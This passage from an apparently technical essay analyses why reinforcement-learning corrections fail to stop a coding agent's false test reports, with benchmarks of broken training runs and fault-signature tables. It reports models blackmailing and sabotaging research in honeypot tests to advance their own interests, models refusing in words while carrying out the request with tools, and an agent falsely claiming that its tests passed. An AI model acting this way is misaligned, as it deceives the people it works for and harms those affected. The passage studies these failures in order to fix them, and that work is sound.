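"Failed to discourage" could mean either that training never penalised the behaviour or that the correction didn't carry over. Claude 4's alignment training contained very little agentic data, and its chat data didn't prevent blackmail in an agentic setting. A chatbot without tools has few opportunities to blackmail anyone, so training had probably penalised related conduct, such as helping a user with something harmful, far more often than blackmail. The correction would then have had to carry over to a different behaviour as well as a different setting.

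The experiment with the advice data is the most informative. The data contained no agentic dilemmas, yet training on it brought the misalignment rate down to about 1 per cent. Missing agentic samples therefore can't be the whole explanation, since the right kind of chat training did transfer. But the team generated the data from a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests, so the data covered that subject without the agentic setting.

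The first honeypot dataset supports the same conclusion. It closely matched the tests, but training on it reduced misalignment only from 22 to 15 per cent, so adding samples of the right situation was not enough. That result comes from imitating good responses, though, not from penalising bad ones. Kutasov and colleagues say they have used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with similar effects, but they give no figures.

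The environments with unused tools suggest that the chat format accounts for part of the gap, because the harmful requests did not change. But the team also changed the system prompts, so the effect may not come from the tools. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI was called Claude than when it had another name. This suggests that some restraint did carry over to the agentic setting, though it depended partly on the name.

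The experiments with stories and constitutional documents are less relevant to this question because they changed the model's default behaviour, which could help whether the original fault was missing samples or poor transfer.

The results make it more likely that the chat data of the time transferred poorly than that only agentic samples could have prevented blackmail. They also show that training on the missing kind of scenario may not prevent misbehaviour elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from those honeypots. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new agentic scenarios and found some in which later models, including Claude models that score zero for blackmail, still took misaligned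 actions.

### Correct rewards and misleading cues

The problem is easier to study in simple games, where the reward is certain to be right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward is for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding enemies and obstacles well. They call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its reward specified.

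During training, "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so nothing in the data favoured one over the other. Placing the coin at a random position in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further.

This result could reflect either coverage or transfer. Two per cent of a long training run is still many levels, and the agent may have learned from them directly. Or those levels may have made position an unreliable cue, so that what the agent learned about coins applied everywhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication that favours transfer. Its training levels had coins only in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level, spread evenly over that area. That small amount of variation was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere in a level.

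A little variation in training isn't always enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right-hand corner, then widened the area where the cheese could appear. As the area grew, the agent got better at finding cheese placed anywhere, but it kept using the corner as a cue until the area was quite large. For the coding agent, a few Java tasks might or might not be enough to break a link between honest reporting and Python, so the developers would have to test it.

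These experiments also show why a success rate needs a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right still collected 59 per cent of coins in new positions. An agent that just cycled through moving right and jumping right collected 55.5 per cent, because many coins lay in its path, so the 59 per cent is little evidence of partial transfer. In the same study, an agent continued to learn in the changed levels without any reward information and came to pursue the coin, a remedy that works only through transfer.

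Langosco and colleagues also distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a badly specified reward. In a new situation, an agent with the wrong goal scores poorly by the training reward, whereas an agent that exploits a bad reward scores well. The coding agent's developers can apply this by running their training judge on false reports from customers' Java projects. If the judge scores these reports lower than honest ones, the reward works on those projects, and coverage or transfer is at fault. If it scores them the same, adding Java tasks to training won't help, and if it scores them higher, adding those tasks will make the problem worse.

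### Does safety training in chat carry over to tool use?

If harmful requests in training nearly always come as plain conversation, a model may learn to refuse them only in that form. This would resemble CoinRun, where the agent learned to head for the right-hand end of the level because the coin was always there in training.

Several studies have found such a gap. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in simulated workplaces with tools. All six sometimes refused a request in words while using their tools to carry it out. Even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised, they did this 219 times. The researchers scored only the final message, so a model could fetch confidential records, decline to discuss them and still count as having refused. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using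 Tools Agentically* (2026) reports a similar weakness in models that process images as well as text.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured the gap more precisely by giving five open models the same harmful requests as plain chat and with tools available. Among the requests that a model refused in chat, the share that led to unsafe tool calls ranged from 10 per cent for Command R 7B to 52 per cent for Qwen3-14B. Counting only those requests keeps a generally weak tendency to refuse from being mistaken for poor transfer. But the tool version of each request also named the tools to use, so the availability of tools was not the only difference between the two versions.

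The team also looked inside the models for a pattern of activity associated with refusal. This pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and unsafe calls were more likely where it was weak. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented 13 to 90 per cent of unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call. This suggests that what the models learned about refusing in chat only partly carries over to their use of tools.

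Neither study can show whether the gap comes from missing coverage, because both tested finished models without controlling how much tool use the models' safety training had included. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) controlled the training by fine-tuning seven open models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with normal answers. The training data contained no tool calls, so any change in tool use had to come from transfer. They then tested the models on 296 other harmful requests, each with a web address and a tool that could fetch the page.

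Nawal and colleagues found the largest effect in Mistral-Nemo-12B, where the share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell by 61.5 percentage points. The drop was 54.8 points in Hermes-3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. All three still used the tool for at least 94.9 per cent of harmless requests. The results for the other four models are harder to interpret, because a drop in harmful calls shows that a refusal has transferred only if the model can still use the tool normally. Two of the four stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests, one produced repeated tool-call tokens, and one made fewer calls for harmful and harmless requests alike.

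This was a pilot with one supervised training run per model, so it doesn't show how far a penalty from reinforcement learning would transfer. It does show that refusals learned in chat can transfer to tool use, and that how far they transfer depends on the model even when the training data is identical.

Training directly on agentic tasks also works. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes training four models for safety on tasks with simulated tools, after their developers had already safety-trained them. The extra training produced large gains, and 84 per cent of those gains survived later training for helpfulness. The developers' training had therefore left plenty to correct in these tasks, either because it hadn't covered them or because it hadn't carried over to them.

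### Where does the training distribution end?

The same failures, with the same data and model, can count as missing coverage or as failed generalisation, depending on how the developers describe what they meant to train on. If they meant "long coding tasks", Java belongs in that category, and leaving it out was a sampling mistake. If they meant "long Python tasks", Java is a new situation, and the correction failed to generalise.

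The training distribution can be defined so narrowly that every customer's task is new, since no two projects are exactly alike, and any improvement outside training counts as transfer. It can also be defined so broadly, as "everything a customer might ask", that every surviving failure is a gap in the sample. Neither definition is wrong, but they don't help anyone decide what to do.

The label often makes no practical difference. If Java tasks are easy to obtain, the judge can grade them, and Java is the only other language that matters, the developers should add them to training whatever they call the problem. The label starts to matter when there are too many situations to cover one by one.

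Suppose customers use 20 languages, and a tenth of the correction in any one language carries over to each of the others. With all the long tasks in Python, the first changes in log-odds are again −0.1 in Python and −0.01 in every other language. If the developers divide the same number of long tasks equally among all 20, the first change in each language is

$$-0.1\left(\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{19}{20}\times0.1\right)=-0.0145.$$

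Even with complete coverage, about two-thirds of this correction comes from tasks in other languages. If half of the correction carried over instead of a tenth, the first change would be −0.0525, or 3.6 times as large. Coverage does help later, because a run with only Python tasks stops correcting any language once Python reports are honest, while a run with all 20 languages continues to penalise false reports in each.

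A developer who treats the problem as missing coverage will collect more kinds of task, while one who treats it as narrow generalisation will change the training so that the model applies each correction more broadly, for example by varying the features that appear with the trigger or by teaching the reasons for a behaviour. Collecting more kinds of task is the better choice when the list of situations is short and known. But if the new samples come from the evaluation, the developers can no longer use that evaluation to test whether the correction transfers. Kutasov and colleagues prefer to train on data unlike their tests partly for this reason.

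### Varying the training mix

The developers can measure coverage and transfer together by training several copies of the agent, varying only how many of the long tasks are in Java. They keep the total share of long tasks, the judge, the learning rate and the number of updates the same. Then they measure false reports in both languages, using labels that don't come from the judge.

Keeping the total fixed matters because if the developers added Java tasks without removing others, the agent would also see more long tasks, and that alone might make false reports fall faster.

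Let $m$ be the share of long tasks that are in Java, and suppose the transfer fraction $\tau$ is the same in both directions. If the agent starts with the same rate of false reports in both languages, the first update changes the log-odds of a false report in proportion to $m+(1-m)\tau$ for Java and $(1-m)+m\tau$ for Python. The mixture makes no difference when $\tau$ is 1, and each language improves only through its own tasks when $\tau$ is 0. The table shows the formula's results after 100 updates of the reference run, with false reports starting at 50 per cent in both languages. Each cell gives the rate for Python, then for Java.

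| Share of long tasks in Java | The correction carries over fully | A tenth carries over | A tenth carries over, and the judge scores all Java reports alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3%, 3% | 3%, 41% | 3%, 41% |
| 10 per cent | 3%, 3% | 3%, 23% | 3%, 42% |
| 50 per cent | 3%, 3% | 6%, 6% | 6%, 43% |

The run without Java tasks measures only transfer, because nothing else can lower the Java rate. If that rate stays high, the other runs show whether adding Java tasks would help. In the middle column they do help, with little harm to the Python results. In the last column they have no effect, because the agent loses no reward for a false report in Java. The developers would waste effort if they kept adding tasks before repairing the judge. The result would be much the same if the judge worked but the agent made a false report on every Java task.

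Brown and colleagues identified a generalisation failure in their experiments by changing the mix of inputs in the training batches. Kutasov and colleagues did a partial version of this test when they mixed environments with unused tools into their chat training. This varied the format of the training inputs, but none of the inputs contained the kind of dilemma that led to blackmail. A full version would also vary the share of agentic dilemmas while holding the total amount of safety training fixed, and would track behaviour in both chat and the honeypots.

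The formula treats $\tau$ as a constant, but the CoinRun results suggest that the mixture can change it. If a few Java tasks teach the agent that the language is irrelevant, the rate of false reports in Java will fall much faster than the table predicts. The developers can check for this by measuring false reports in a language that none of the runs includes, such as Rust. If the Rust rate falls as the share of Java tasks rises, the mixture has made the correction broader. If only the Java rate falls, the developers can expect false reports to continue in other languages that training leaves out.

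## How well can training logs alone identify the failed stage?

The last test requires training several copies of an agent, which takes several times as much compute as training one. Developers already have the logs from the original run, so they would rather find the fault there. A benchmark of deliberately broken training runs suggests that searching the logs works when the fault is obvious but fails more than half the time when it is subtle.

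### Deliberately broken training runs

*Towards Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes RFT-FaultBench, a set of 779 runs in which a language model trains on an arithmetic task. Eleven runs are healthy. The researchers injected one of 16 faults, grouped into five families, into each of the other 768, so they know the correct diagnosis. The last column of the table relates each family to the four kinds of failure, a comparison the paper does not make.

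| Family | Injected faults | Closest kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Inflated rewards, suppressed rewards, reward hacking | Reward |
| Generation | Empty, repetitive, too short or too long responses | Sampling, loosely, because the rollouts are abnormal |
| Optimisation | Runaway KL divergence, frozen updates, entropy collapse | Update, except that entropy collapse leads to a sampling failure |
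| Credit assignment | Wrong value estimates, unstable advantages, delayed rewards credited to the wrong actions | Update |
| Tools and environment | Failed tool calls, corrupted observations, episodes that end wrongly | No single kind |

The team's software introduces faults by altering the rollouts, rewards, updates or tool results during a run. It can make a fault stronger or weaker, switch it on and off, build it up gradually or start it late. The 320 easy runs, 20 for each type of fault, have obvious symptoms. The 448 hard runs, 28 for each type, contain the same faults in weaker or more localised forms.

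The logs record the reward, KL divergence, entropy, response length, policy loss, return (the total reward from a given point in an episode onwards) and signals from any tools. In a healthy run, the reward rises steadily, entropy falls gradually, and KL divergence and response length stay within a stable range. RFT-FM, the team's diagnostic software, converts the changes in these signals over 20 training steps into a fingerprint, which it classifies by fault type. The team tested the software on runs it had not learned from.

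### What the logs revealed

RFT-FM reached a macro-F1 of 85.5 per cent on the easy faults and 42.2 per cent on the hard ones. F1 combines precision (the share of runs given a label that have that fault) with recall (the share of runs with a fault that are labelled correctly), and macro-F1 is its average over the 16 fault types. Random guessing would score about 6 per cent. Every type has the same number of runs, so RFT-FM's average recall implies that it correctly diagnosed 275 of 320 easy runs but only 175 of 448 hard ones.

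On easy faults, a simple standard classifier that compares each run with the most similar known runs did almost as well as RFT-FM, averaging 89.7 per cent across the five families against RFT-FM's 91.5. Three methods adapted from fault diagnosis in other software averaged only between 34 and 64 per cent. On hard faults, the standard classifier fell to 34.5 per cent and RFT-FM to 50.2. These family averages are higher than RFT-FM's overall scores, so they are better for comparing methods and families than for judging accuracy. Among the hard faults, RFT-FM did best on tool and environment faults, at 67.6 per cent, and worst on credit assignment, at 39.3.

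Credit-assignment faults are also the hardest to tell from healthy training. In the example that Zhang and colleagues plot, a run with unstable advantages has nearly the same reward, KL, entropy and length curves as a healthy run. In a separate detection test, RFT-FM flagged only 48 per cent of the easy credit-assignment runs as faulty. It scored 88 per cent at naming the fault in such runs, but there it chose among the 16 faults and "healthy" was not an option. A developer who doesn't yet know whether a run is faulty faces the harder task of detection.

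Frozen updates and entropy collapse also look similar in training logs, though Zhang and colleagues could tell them apart to some extent. They need different fixes, since frozen updates need a repair to the update and entropy collapse needs more varied rollouts. The entropy curve should help distinguish them, because entropy stays near its starting value if the model isn't changing. But entropy also falls in healthy runs, so a mild collapse can look like ordinary progress.

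Detection depends heavily on knowing what healthy training looks like. RFT-FM normally measures how far each signal departs from a profile of healthy runs. Without that profile, its F1 for detecting faults fell from 88.0 to 21.2 per cent on easy runs and from 73.9 to 2.2 per cent on hard ones. It found only five of the 448 faults in the hard runs. The team did not repeat this test for identifying which fault had occurred. This is a reason for the coding agent's developers to keep the logs of runs that worked, on the same tasks and with the same settings.

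The benchmark's 11 healthy runs are too few to show how often RFT-FM raises false alarms. Its detection precision of 99.6 per cent is high partly because almost every run in the benchmark is faulty. The figures imply that it wrongly flagged one of the 11 healthy runs, or 9 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 to about 40 per cent. If a laboratory had 1,000 runs, 100 of them with subtle faults, RFT-FM would flag about 59 of the faulty runs and 82 of the healthy ones at the benchmark's rates, so most alarms would be false.

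### Automatic repair

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a diagnosis could lead to an automatic repair. They gave a language model the diagnosis and the training settings, had it propose a small change to the settings, and ran the training again. They counted the repair as a success if the new run's anomaly score, which measures its departure from healthy training, was lower than before.

The score fell in 46 per cent of cases, but in the median case it rose by 5.8 per cent. The results by family imply 80 attempts:

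| Family | Attempts in which the score fell | Median change in anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 6 of 15 | 63% worse |
| Generation | 12 of 20 | 18% better |
| Optimisation | 4 of 15 | 27% worse |
| Credit assignment | 4 of 15 | 38% worse |
| Tools and environment | 11 of 15 | 13% better |

Even the 46 per cent is weak evidence that the repairs worked. Two runs with identical settings differ by chance, so rerunning a faulty configuration without repairs might lower the score about half the time. Including such reruns as a control would show how much the repairs contributed. Another weakness is that the score measures whether the curves look normal, which can happen without the model getting better at arithmetic.

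The poor result for reward faults is unsurprising, because changing the learning rate or KL penalty can't correct a grader that scores the wrong thing. If the coding agent's grader ignores the closing message, the developers have to rewrite the grader.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The benchmark shows that logs contain information about the cause of a failure, but its accuracy figures are probably higher than the coding agent's developers could expect.

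After each run, a program checked whether the logs showed the expected signature of the injected fault, and the team kept only the runs that passed. This ensures the labels are meaningful, but it excludes faults that leave no trace in the logs, the ones that would trouble the coding agent's developers most. For example, false reports confined to a few long tasks barely change the batch averages.

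The runs were also short, at about 20 steps for the easy faults and 36 on average for the hard ones, and some failures take longer to develop. All the runs used one small task and one training framework, so a classifier that detects a frozen update in arithmetic training might miss it in a coding agent, whose rewards and response lengths vary for other reasons.

Every faulty run had a single injected fault, but in practice one fault can hide another. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes trying to train a 14-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs. In the first run, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 within 30 steps. Verma stopped the collapse by changing the clipping rule and adding a small KL penalty, but made both changes at once, so it was unclear which had helped. Later runs exposed a bias towards long answers and then a learning rate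 that stayed too high. The sixth run remained stable until step 146, but its reward levelled off. Verma concluded that the tasks were too hard for a model of that size, which is a sampling failure that the earlier instability had hidden.

Finally, the benchmark contains no generalisation fault, and training logs alone could not reveal one. Two agents could have identical training curves, yet only one of them might make false reports in customers' Java projects. The logs would not reveal missing coverage either, since a run without long tasks may be healthy for the tasks it does contain.

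Accuracy in naming the failed stage could be higher than accuracy in naming the exact fault, because the benchmark's 16 fault types are finer than the four kinds of failure and some mistakes between types are harmless. For example, confusing empty responses with very short ones counts as an error, but would probably lead a developer to inspect the same part of the system.

### One symptom, several causes

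Engineers have long relied on lists of symptoms and likely causes. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed et al., 2024) turned such a list into software for older kinds of reinforcement learning, such as training an agent to balance a pole. The software monitors a run, applies fixed rules and prints warnings with suggested remedies. It correctly diagnosed 10 of 12 faults in programs posted on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

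Some of the symptoms RLExplorer detects can come from failures at different stages. If an agent remains highly uncertain about its decisions, for example, it may have explored too little, which is a sampling failure, or the program may be computing its gradients wrongly, which is an update failure. In one of the two cases that RLExplorer missed, the program calculated its long-term rewards incorrectly. RLExplorer warned that uncertainty wasn't falling and that the reward was far from its maximum, but it didn't find the error.

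Verma's book, subtitled "What Broke & Why", is a similar guide for language models that matches each symptom with a first check. It draws on Verma's own failed runs and on known bugs in training software, not on controlled tests. The table lists four of its symptoms, with the causes sorted by the stages used here.

| Symptom | Possible causes | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward stays at zero | Sampling: the model never succeeds. Reward: the grader misreads answers, or returns no value and the trainer records a zero | Spread of rewards within groups, then the code that extracts answers |
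| Reward is above zero but the share of tasks solved stays flat | Sampling: the tasks are out of reach. Reward: the model earns points for activity instead of success | Whether the model can ever solve the tasks, and how often it earns a reward |
| Reward spread falls to zero | Update: clipping has driven the model towards one response. Sampling: the tasks are all too easy or too hard | Entropy, and the share of groups with identical rewards |
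| Training reward rises while the evaluation score falls | Reward: the model exploits the grader. Update: training also reinforces text that came from tools. Measurement: the evaluation formats its prompts differently | The separate parts of the reward, and the model's actual behaviour |

The third row corresponds to the similar fingerprints in RFT-FaultBench. Verma recommends a different clipping rule if entropy has collapsed, but different prompts or larger groups if every attempt at a task earns the same reward. Verma distinguishes the two cases by the share of groups with identical rewards. This works early on, but once a model gives the same response every time, its groups have identical rewards too. The start of the log is then more informative, as it was in Gao and Gao's collapsed run. If groups still had mixed rewards when entropy fell, the choice of tasks was not the original problem.

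A flat reward with no error message is the most ambiguous symptom. Besides the causes in the first row, Verma describes a bug in which the trainer updates the weights but the program that generates the rollouts never receives them. The reward then stays where it started, and the log doesn't show why. Frozen updates in RFT-FaultBench have the same effect. The policy loss doesn't identify the cause either, because in GRPO the advantages in each group average zero, so the loss can be close to zero even when the model is learning.

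In the last row, a difference in prompt format can look like a generalisation failure. The coding agent might have learned to report honestly but still perform badly in an evaluation that presents tasks in an unfamiliar format. One clue is a high rate of badly formatted outputs during evaluation and none during training.

Verma also advises checking for six kinds of problem before changing the algorithm:

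1. Does the untrained model solve almost none or almost all of the tasks? If so, suspect the data.
2. Does the training reward rise while performance on the real task falls? Suspect the reward.
3. Does the evaluation score fail to follow the training reward, or is the gain no larger than the usual difference between runs? Suspect the evaluation.
4. Is the reward flat with no error message? Suspect the connection between the trainer and the program that generates rollouts.
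5. Did a healthy run stop suddenly after hours of training? Suspect the hardware or storage.
6. Did the run crash on its first step? Suspect a setting.

This order makes sense because most of the checks take little effort. But the list has no separate entry for a correction that fails to generalise, so a developer following it might attribute the resulting gap between training and evaluation to a faulty reward or a faulty evaluation when both are sound.

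The guide also gives numerical limits, such as intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps, but Verma calls these starting points and advises developers to measure their own. The RFT-FM experiment supports that advice, since detection nearly failed without a healthy profile for comparison. Verma's monitoring program stops a run when entropy is low, the reward spread has collapsed and the evaluation score has stopped improving. Low entropy alone isn't enough, because entropy also falls when a model is getting better at its task. The evaluation score has to be measured outside the training logs.

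### Reproducing a failure on a smaller model

When the logs fit several causes, engineers can try to reproduce the failure under controlled conditions. This is expensive for a large model, so Wang, Zhou and colleagues build cheaper stand-ins for mixture-of-experts models in *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026). They group similar experts, keep only the most frequently used expert in each group and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

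Training a version of a model with fewer experts can take much less compute. One training step of DeepSeek-V3.2 took 50 minutes on 512 processors, while a version with 16 of its 256 experts per layer took 12 minutes on 64. Compute per step fell from 426.7 to 12.8 processor-hours, a factor of 33. For the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, keeping 48 of 128 experts cut compute by about 55 per cent.

Wang and colleagues tested whether these smaller models, or *proxies*, respond to faults as the originals do. In one test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, they reduced the numerical precision of a scaling factor used to calculate token probabilities during rollouts. The gap between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities shifted and KL divergence rose in both the original and the 48-expert proxy. In the other test, they collected rollouts and rewards as usual but never updated the model. The reward improved much less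 than in healthy training in both the original and the proxy. The proxies matched the direction and timing of these changes, but not their size.

Both faults concern the update or the software around it, where a proxy is most likely to resemble the full model. A proxy may be a poor guide to sampling failures, because removing experts changes what the model can do. The 48-expert proxy solved 48 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, while the full model solved 93.5 per cent. By the formula $q(1-q)$, a prompt with a 48 per cent success rate gives about four times the learning signal of one with a 93.5 per cent rate. Training could therefore stall in the full model because nearly every group succeeds, yet proceed normally in the proxy. Keeping 64 experts raised the proxy's score to 86 per cent, which would reduce this difference but require more computing resources.

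A proxy of the coding agent might also make false reports at a different rate, or on different tasks, so the developers would have to measure its false reports before using it to study the correction. If a frozen update flattened the proxy's reward, matching the flat reward in the original run, that would show only that a frozen update could explain the original curve, because a grader that returned no score could also flatten the proxy's reward.

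## Which measurements, taken together, tell the four failures apart?

A frozen update and a grader that returns no score both flatten the reward curve. To tell them apart, developers need a second measurement that only one of these faults affects. Engineers who diagnose physical machinery choose such measurements with a *fault signature table*.

### How engineers separate faults

Each row of the table is a measurement and each column is a fault. A cell contains 1 if the fault disturbs the measurement and 0 if it doesn't, and a fault's column is its *signature*. *Fault Isolability with Different Forms of the Faults–Symptoms Relation* (Kościelny, Syfert and colleagues, 2016) gives the basic rule that a set of measurements can separate two faults if and only if their signatures differ.

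Their example is a pair of water tanks. Water flows into one tank, through a pipe into the other and then out, while sensors record the inflow and the two water levels. Three checks test whether these readings fit the physics, one for each tank and one for the whole system. Of the seven possible faults, a clog in the connecting pipe is the only one that disturbs the checks on both tanks but not the check on the whole system. The other six form three pairs, and the two faults in each pair disturb the same checks. For instance, a leak in the upstream tank disturbs the same checks as a faulty inflow sensor.

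Kościelny and colleagues then derived a fourth check that is unaffected by errors in one of the level sensors. This check distinguished a fault in that sensor from a fault in the other level sensor, but the remaining two pairs of faults still looked the same. An extra measurement therefore helps only if the faults affect it differently. The order in which symptoms appear can also separate faults, as the start of the log did for the training run that ended with identical rewards.

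Engineers also have to decide what a passed test proves. *Bridging Hardware and Software Diagnosis* (Travé-Massuyès and Wotawa, 2024) describes a similar system with ten components and four tests. When only one particular test fails, the pattern matches only a faulty controller. That conclusion relies on the three passed tests to clear the components they cover, because the failed test alone shows only that the controller or one of two sensors is faulty. A test with too little data can easily pass when a fault is present, so its result doesn't clear the components it covers. Developers often face this problem in training because the target behaviour may be rare.

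### A signature table for the four failures

Suppose the coding agent still makes false test reports in customers' projects. The developers can take five measurements, all of which need labels made by comparing each closing message with its command log, not labels from the grader.

| Measurement | Sampling failure | Reward failure | Update failure | Generalisation failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of triggers, and of both kinds of report, in the rollouts | Abnormal | Normal | Normal | Normal |
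| Reward gap on matched prompts | No reading | Abnormal | Normal | Normal |
| Change in the probability of recorded behaviours across one update | No reading | Abnormal | Abnormal | Normal |
| Rate of false reports on fresh prompts from training situations | Abnormal | Abnormal | Abnormal | Normal |
| Rate of false reports in new situations | Abnormal | Abnormal | Abnormal | Abnormal |

"Abnormal" means that a count is too low, the gap is near zero or negative, the probabilities don't move in the right direction, or the rate stays high. "No reading" means that the rollouts contain too few cases for a meaningful measurement.

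The five measurements together can separate the four failures, because each failure has a different column in the table. The two rates in the last two rows are not enough on their own, since they are the same for sampling, reward and update failures. Each stage depends on the ones before it, so the first abnormal result down a column shows which stage failed.

The table above can identify a failure only when no other failure is present. Varga (2017), in *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide*, calls such a table *weakly isolating*, meaning that all its columns differ, and calls it *strongly isolating* if it can also identify any number of simultaneous faults. For example, if training contains almost no long tasks and the grader also ignores the closing message, the results look just like those of a sampling failure alone. The developers therefore have to repeat the measurements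 after each repair.

The table also describes ideal conditions. *A Realistic Simulation Testbed of A Turbocharged Spark-Ignited Engine System* (2020) treats a similar table for engines as the best case, because the table ignores the size of the faults, errors in the model and outside disturbances. With noisy data, someone has to choose a threshold between normal and abnormal, and a poor choice causes false alarms or missed faults.

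### Counts of triggers and behaviours

The developers need three counts from their existing rollouts: the number of long-task rollouts, the number of those with a false report, and the number of groups that contain both honest and false reports. Low counts reveal a sampling failure, but they don't show whether the grader and the update would work with more cases. Only testing the reward gap on additional cases can show this for the grader.

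Adequate counts of successes and failures among the sampled answers rule out a sampling failure, but not a reward, update or generalisation failure. *Where RL Breaks* (Wang and Chen, 2026) describes failures in mathematics and other question answering that persisted throughout training even though other sampled answers to the same question were often correct. The counts would therefore have looked adequate. Short phrases in a rollout, such as "let's recheck", strongly predicted whether it would fail.

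### The reward gap on matched prompts

The comparison has to match prompts because the agent may make false reports mainly on hard tasks. Suppose the grader scores only the code, which passes on 30 per cent of hard tasks and 70 per cent of easier ones. If 90 per cent of false reports come from hard tasks and 90 per cent of honest ones come from easier tasks, false reports earn 0.34 on average and honest ones 0.66. The gap of 0.32 comes entirely from task difficulty, since the reports don't affect the score. Comparing honest and false reports from the same prompt removes most of this error.

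Code quality can still vary between rollouts from one prompt, so an alternative is to edit a single rollout. *RATE* (2024) uses a language model to rewrite a response so that only one attribute changes, then compares the reward model's scores. Rewriting can change other things by accident, so a second rewrite changes the attribute back. If the score doesn't return to its original level, the rewriting itself has affected the score. For the coding agent, the developers could leave the code and command log alone and change a closing claim that all tests passed into an admission that the agent never ran them.

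A measured gap near zero could mean that the grader ignores the report or that there were too few cases, and the counts show which. If the gap is clearly positive, the failure could still be in the update or in generalisation. The developers can tell these apart by checking what one update does to the model.

### The change across one update

For this test, the developers save the model before and after an update on a batch that contains both kinds of report. They then calculate how probable each copy of the model finds the recorded behaviours. The relevant tokens are those that decide the behaviour, such as the command that starts the tests and the closing message. If $\Delta\log\pi$ is the change in log-probability, the result is

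$$D=\text{mean}\,\Delta\log\pi(\text{honest})-\text{mean}\,\Delta\log\pi(\text{false}).$$

$D$ should be positive if honest reports scored higher. In the reference run, where half the reports on long tasks were false and one update moved the log-odds by −0.1, $D$ would be about 0.1. We use a difference because an update can raise or lower the probability of all the recorded messages together.

Measuring how an update changes the model's probabilities takes far fewer rollouts than comparing how often the behaviour occurs, because the probabilities show even a very small change directly. The developers should use the rounded copy of the weights, which generates the rollouts. If one update shows no change, they should repeat the test over about 100 updates, because they might otherwise mistake a delay from rounding for a permanent failure.

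If $D$ is near zero, either the rewards did not favour honest reports, or they did and the algorithm failed to respond. The reward gap shows which happened. If the gap is clear but the probabilities did not change, the update is at fault.

A very simple task can then help find the fault. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* advises developers to try their algorithm on small problems with a known best possible score. They could reward the coding agent for ending its message with a word it already uses half the time. Sampling and reward then work by construction, so if the word doesn't become more common, the training code or its settings must be at fault. Success is less informative, because a short task doesn't test credit assignment over several hundred actions.

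### Rates on fresh prompts and in new situations

Any of the four failures could produce a high rate of false reports in customers' projects. Comparing that rate with the rate on fresh long tasks of the kind used in training separates a generalisation failure from the other three. If both rates are high, the counts can show whether sampling is at fault.

The prompts have to be new because the agent may have learned to report honestly only on the exact tasks it trained on. Suppose $D$ was positive after one update but the rate on new prompts hasn't fallen. Either the correction is too narrow even within the training situations, or later updates have reversed it. To find out, the developers can compare the probabilities that the starting and current models assign to the same recorded reports. If the change has disappeared, later updates have reversed it.

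Both rates must be measured on enough separate tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that treating related questions as independent can make a result look much more precise than it is. On one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, the correct standard error was about three times the simple estimate. Similarly, 40 rollouts on each of 25 long tasks give a less precise estimate than one rollout on each of 1,000 tasks. In Miller's example with questions of evenly spread difficulty, taking $K$ answers to each question multiplies the variance by $(1+2/K)/3$ compared with taking one. Six answers per question cut the variance by 56 per cent, and no number of answers can cut it by more than 67 per cent.

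Testing the old and new versions of the agent on the same tasks also makes the comparison more precise, because tasks that are hard for one are usually hard for the other. If their scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is half what it would be if they were tested on separate, independent sets of tasks, according to Miller's formula.

### Interventions that aim at one stage

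When a measurement shows that something is abnormal, an intervention can test whether changing it removes the false reports. Brown and colleagues recommend finding the stage that is failing, considering which properties of the training setup affect it, and adjusting those properties to see whether the behaviour changes.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) changed sampling and reward separately in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. In one experiment, the model earned a reward only if its output contained a particular film quotation. Some copies of the model first had supervised training that made the quotation more likely. All copies then had the same reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each model produced the quotation, as a percentage of 10,000 samples.

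| Model | Original model, before | Original model, after | With supervised training, before | With supervised training, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 0 | 42.8 | 100 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5 | 99.9 | 28.8 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.0 | 92.5 |

The original Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation, so it never earned the reward. After supervised training taught the model to produce the quotation, the same reward and algorithm made the behaviour universal. We would expect this result if sampling was at fault and the other stages worked.

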